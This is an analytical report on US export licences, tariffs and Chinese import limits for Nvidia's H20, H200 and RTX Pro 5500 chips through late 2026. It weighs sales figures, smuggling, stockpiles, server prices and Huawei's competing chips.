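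Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the change in a BIS press release, arguing that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". At a hearing in December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accused Huang of risking national security to raise Nvidia's profits. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) also records her warning that the Chinese military could use American AI technology against the United States.

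Because of the laboratory check, Nvidia must bring H200 chips into the United States before sending them to China. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, but BIS still refuses by default to allow shipments to China from any third country. On entering the United States, the chips are subject to a tariff that Trump proclaimed on 14 January, the day before the licence rule took effect.

The proclamation published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) puts a 25% duty on certain advanced chips but exempts those for American data centres, repairs, research, start-ups and various other domestic uses. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains that this leaves the duty on chips not intended for use in the United States. Importers can often reclaim duty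 on goods that they re-export, but the proclamation rules out refunds. An importer would pay $5,000 on a chip with a customs value of $20,000. Nvidia confirmed in its annual report that the required inspection would make its H200s subject to the tariff.

The arrangement is probably meant to avoid the US Constitution's ban on export taxes. The government never published a regulation for its August 2025 plan to take 15% of Nvidia's China sales. A duty on chips entering the US raises similar revenue without formally taxing an export. The proclamation's stated reason, however, is the risk that dependence on foreign chips poses to national security.

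### Ten approved buyers and "very few" shipments

By May 2026 Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. BIS does not publish individual licences. The number comes from Reuters, which repeated it in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026).

Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that "very few shipments" had taken place under the licences. He called the quantity "trivial", according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). This is stronger than most evidence about the trade, because Kessler spoke publicly and his agency issues the licences. But a low export count could mean that China was blocking imports, that buyers disliked the American terms, or that deliveries had only just begun.

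His description was soon out of date. Nvidia made $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter ending 25 October and then stopped shipping. Colette Kress, who was briefly interim chief executive, announced the halt on 17 November without giving a reason.

### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Some Chinese companies use Nvidia chips without importing them under licence. They can buy smuggled chips or rent computing time in a data centre in a country such as Malaysia. Renting leaves Chinese customs nothing to inspect, because only data crosses the border.

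A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' renting of computing power abroad. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the rule as the first policy response to the scandal around Huang. He had resigned that month amid allegations about his personal conduct, including a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia chips. Nvidia later reinstated him.

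Chinese regulators reportedly wanted companies to keep most of their Nvidia chips outside the mainland, and the US rule was making that harder.

Appearing before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang told its chairman, Tim Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). It was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were being smuggled to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

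Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he told the committee that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. These statements concern what the company believed and leave open whether it should have known better. The admission carries weight because it went against Nvidia's interests. But it concerns breaches of US export controls, and is not evidence of what Chinese customs officers found or whether importers made false declarations to them.

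### Chip controls in the defence bill

Congress may soon restrict sales further. Three bills on chip exports are on course to become part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for decades. Scott backed them for the first time on the day of the hearing, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

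House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which partly relays Bloomberg. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, which could include the H200. It also addresses remote use of chips in foreign data centres. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips. As of 4 December, leaders had not released the final text, and the measures were not law.

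The remaining bill, the Chip Security Act, would require the Commerce Department to mandate location tracking or inventory checks for exported advanced AI chips. When CAC questioned the H20's safety in July 2025, it could cite only calls for such tracking, but it could cite a US law if the bill passes.

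## What sales, stockpiles, prices and Chinese chip output show

Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended on 26 October 2025, according to Colette Kress in Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). The port inspections began during that quarter. These sales were about 1% of the $4.6 billion from two quarters earlier, and between 1% and 2.5% of the $2 billion to $5 billion that Nvidia had said it might ship.

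| Quarter ending | Chip | Nvidia's sales | Share of its total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2025 | H20 | $4.6 billion | 10% |
| 27 July 2025 | H20 | None to customers in China | 0% |
| 26 October 2025 | H20 | About $50 million | 0.1% |
| 26 July 2026 | H200 | Under $0.9 billion | Under 1% |
| 25 October 2026 | H200 | $2.4 billion | 2% |

### Why the H20 figures say little about customs

H20 sales to China had already fallen to zero by July 2025 because the US licence requirement of April had stopped the trade. Chinese policy can therefore explain only why sales failed to recover after the US issued the first licences in August.

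Customs inspections are a weak explanation even for the failed recovery. They probably started in the second half of September, so they covered at most six of the quarter's 13 weeks. Regulators had been warning companies against the H20 since the summer. The US plan to take 15% of the proceeds was also unsettled, and the legal risk gave Nvidia its own reason to hold back.

Kress said that "sizable purchase orders never materialized", and blamed geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. A lack of orders fits the private guidance to buyers better than the port checks, since customs officers can only hold up chips that someone has ordered. Some importers, however, may have heard about the checks early and decided not to order. Kress did not say how much of the shortfall was due to competition. Nvidia has an interest in stressing competition because it argues that US controls strengthen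 its Chinese rivals.

The accounts could also fail to show any effect from the customs crackdown. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers and distributors, who supply the final user. If customs officers stopped a chip after that first sale, the sale would normally still count as Nvidia revenue.

### The H200 charge and the sales of autumn 2026

Nvidia (2026) gave more direct evidence about the H200 in its report for the quarter to 26 July 2026. It wrote that Washington had licensed small amounts for particular customers in China, but that "such sales were restricted by the PRC government". The company had been unable to sell everything its licences covered. This is the best evidence from any named party that the Chinese government was holding the chip back, because investors can sue over false statements in such a filing and Nvidia had little to gain from annoying Beijing. In that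 passage, Nvidia did not mention customs or explain how the government restricted sales.

Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge for surplus H200 stock and purchase commitments in the first half of the fiscal year that began in late January 2026. The H20 had cost it $4.5 billion. The difference probably reflects the products more than the severity of the two restrictions, because Nvidia sells the H200 worldwide but designed the H20 only for China.

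After the charge, Nvidia shipped a fraction of the chips that Washington allowed. These sales brought in under $890 million, less than 1% of its quarterly data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion. Nvidia paid the 25% US tariff on these chips itself because it could not pass any of it on to customers. The tariff therefore cannot explain why Chinese companies bought so few, although it did make the sales less attractive to Nvidia.

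Licensed sales rose to $2.4 billion in the following quarter, Nvidia's best result for a China-bound chip since April 2025. That was about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported on 17 November. The company had stopped shipping by then, and its outlook for the next quarter assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, which reproduces the press release.

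That assumption is weak evidence about future sales, because Nvidia made the same one in August for a quarter in which it went on to sell $2.4 billion. The halt in shipments is a better reason to expect low sales.

### Ten thousand chips per company, and 600,000 in Hong Kong

Nvidia chips sold to Chinese companies have not necessarily entered mainland China. In November 2026, two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. One person added that several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 of the chips in the previous few months. The Financial Times, citing two people, had reported the same quantity for ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to Tom's Hardware.

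Ten thousand H200s is about a tenth of the largest allowance per company that the press has reported under the US licences, but they can do as much arithmetic as about 67,000 H20s. Deliveries of this size do not fit a complete ban, but they fit the reported policy of admitting some H200s for training and leaving inference to Chinese processors. If five companies received 10,000 each, these deliveries brought 50,000 H200s into the mainland, one for every 12 waiting in Hong Kong.

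The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At an illustrative $20,000 each, the chips would be worth $12 billion, but Nvidia's H200 sales to China in the two quarters to October were less than $3.3 billion. Nvidia may still own most of the stock. The Financial Times reported in August that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s, built largely for Chinese customers, but Tom's Hardware's account of the report does not say where they were. The timing also raises doubts. A US official called exports under the licences "trivial" in mid-July, so nearly all of the 600,000 would have had to pass through the United States for inspection in under four months, at more than 5,000 a day.

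The claim that a large stockpile exists is therefore more credible than any exact figure for its size. If the stockpile exists, H200s are scarce on the mainland more because of a lack of permission than a lack of chips. The stockpile is less useful as a measure of demand, because Reuters did not report how many of the chips had a committed buyer.

Regulators reportedly wanted companies to use most of their licensed chips in Hong Kong, but the city cannot supply the power to run them, according to the headline of the Tom's Hardware article. Each H200 can draw about 700 watts, so 600,000 would need about 420 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers.

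### What server prices add

By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s. One person told Reuters this was about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the US government bars Nvidia from selling to China, cost more than 20 million yuan.

The United States still barred the H200 from China in October 2025, so the previous year's lower price was already for chips that had got around US export controls. Washington has since licensed sales, which should have made the servers cheaper if American rules were the main obstacle. They became more expensive instead, and Beijing's refusal to approve large imports would help explain why.

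Prices may have risen for other reasons. Chinese companies wanted more computing power than a year before, and Nvidia reported high memory and system prices across the industry. Comparing prices in Hong Kong and on the mainland would show how much the border adds, but Reuters gave no Hong Kong price. Reuters also had only one source for the increase, and its figures are asking prices, which buyers may not have paid.

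High prices on the mainland also reward the intermediaries who, according to Reuters' sources, were bringing in small quantities by indirect routes.

### Six million orders for a workstation card

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered at least three million RTX Pro 5500 cards at about $11,400 each, and orders from China as a whole passed six million, according to the Reuters story on BNN Bloomberg. One source said Nvidia had told partners to expect only 5% to 10% of what they asked for. Another said Nvidia could make no more than three million of the cards worldwide in 2027.

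Chinese companies had ordered at least twice the maximum global output for the coming year. Some of these orders are probably inflated, because a buyer that needs 50,000 cards and expects to receive one in ten has good reason to order 500,000. But even a tenth of the six million cards ordered would cost about $6.8 billion, well above what Nvidia earned from the H20 in the quarter to April 2025.

A Shenzhen-listed company gave a much smaller but more reliable figure, disclosing on 13 October that it would buy 20,000 of the cards. It warned investors that shortages and foreign technology restrictions could delay or reduce the delivery, according to *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (Kwon, 2026), an article from the Korean news site iNews24.

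Kwon also says Chinese companies had avoided the RTX Pro 6000D because it cost too much for its performance, but were now competing for the RTX Pro 5500, which performs about as well. Nvidia had since discontinued the 6000D, and its price in China had doubled. The regulators' order against the 6000D may also have discouraged buyers earlier. Even so, a rush for such a modest chip suggests that computing power had become much scarcer in China over the year.

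Deliveries had not begun when these reports appeared. Bloomberg reported on 4 November that the buyers expected to receive only 1% of their orders over the next four months. Europa Press' *Nvidia solo será capaz de cubrir el 1% de la demanda* (2026) gave the same figure. That would be about 60,000 cards. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026), a summary of the Bloomberg report, said that one large buyer's internal projection was for deliveries to reach 700,000 cards by the end of 2027. This is about 12% of the orders, slightly more than Reuters' source expected.

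The immediate limit on this card is manufacturing. Nvidia relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make its chips and is giving priority to more profitable products such as Rubin, its newest generation for data centres. Nvidia, however, blamed governments. *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reported the company's complaint about "outdated" curbs in October. Two weeks later, a spokesperson criticised both the American export restrictions and China's limits on imports.

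The orders will show how selective Beijing intends to be about imported chips. Chinese companies plan to use the RTX Pro 5500 mainly for inference, which officials had reportedly reserved for domestic processors when they agreed to let in some H200s. If officials admit the card in large numbers, they will give up part of that protection. So far, the industry ministry has reportedly only signaled that it might allow the purchases.

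### How Huawei's chips compare

Regulators had justified the September 2025 restrictions on the grounds that Chinese processors matched the chips Nvidia could sell in China. Whether that was true depends on the task. The main domestic rival at the time was Huawei's Ascend 910C. SemiAnalysis gave the specifications below for it, and the last column repeats the earlier calculation for a model with 70 GB of weights.

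| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Most tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 trillion | 96 GB | 4.0 terabytes per second | 57 |
| Ascend 910C | About 780 trillion | 128 GB | 3.2 terabytes per second | 46 |
| H200 | 990 trillion | 141 GB | 4.8 terabytes per second | 69 |

The Ascend has more than five times the H20's arithmetic speed, so it should be far better for training if the software and the links between chips work well. The H20 reads its memory 25% faster, so it is better at generating text for a single user. The Ascend reads memory much faster than the RTX Pro 6000D, which reaches 1.4 terabytes per second. The regulators' judgement was therefore defensible for the RTX Pro 6000D but only partly right for the H20.

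On paper, the Ascend also comes fairly close to the H200, with nearly 80% of its arithmetic speed and two-thirds of its memory bandwidth. But Reuters reported that the H200 has capabilities Chinese alternatives have yet to match, and that it is useful for training, particularly with Nvidia's software.

That software is CUDA, a set of programming tools and ready-made routines that AI developers have built on for nearly two decades. Code written for CUDA does not run directly on an Ascend chip. Engineers have to adapt it to Huawei's software, CANN, then find the errors and tune the slow parts. The work is easier to justify for inference, where a company can adapt one finished model and run it millions of times. Researchers who train new models keep changing their code, and a fault can waste weeks of computing on thousands of chips. This helps explain why companies moved inference to domestic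 chips first.

### Whether Chinese factories could fill the gap

Chinese chipmakers also have to produce enough of these processors. In 2025 they aimed to triple the country's output in 2026. Orders and prices in autumn 2026 suggest that output did not meet demand, but the chipmakers may still have met their target, because demand was also growing quickly.

Limits on supply make it doubtful that Chinese chipmakers will catch up quickly. Huawei, Cambricon and Alibaba's chip division T-Head all face manufacturing limits and have trouble obtaining advanced components, according to Radar Digital. Kwon points to restricted access to the machines that make advanced chips. Blocking Nvidia's products does not directly lift these limits.

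An import restriction increases a domestic chipmaker's sales only if the chipmaker has more chips to sell. If Huawei can already sell every Ascend chip it makes, turning away an Nvidia H200 reduces China's computing power without adding to Huawei's sales. The restriction could still help Huawei in the longer run by making future orders more certain, which helps finance new factories, and by pushing engineers to adapt their software to Chinese chips.

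### Nvidia's market share: 55% or zero

Estimates of Nvidia's remaining share in China seem to contradict each other. The market-research firm IDC put it at about 55% of the country's AI server market in 2025, which leaves at most 45% for Chinese suppliers. But Jensen Huang has told investors that Nvidia's share fell from 95% to zero.

The two figures measure different things. IDC's figure covers a whole year, including the months before the US stopped H20 exports in April. Huang was describing where the share had ended up for data-centre chips that Nvidia could sell to China. Servers can also reach customers long after Nvidia has sold the chips inside them.

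The difference in period does not fully explain the gap. If Nvidia had 95% of the market until its sales stopped and nothing afterwards, 58% of the year's servers would have to have been sold before the stop for its share to average 55%. But the April licence requirement came when little more than a quarter of the year had passed. Servers built from existing stock probably account for some of the rest, along with other Nvidia cards that remained legal to export. Smuggled chips may also have added to the total if IDC counted them.

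Huang's figure of "zero" was close to the truth for new sales in late 2025. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) reported that Nvidia described its data-centre chip sales to China as essentially nil. Those sales were $50 million in a quarter when its data-centre revenue was $51 billion. The figure was no longer accurate a year later, when Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in three months.
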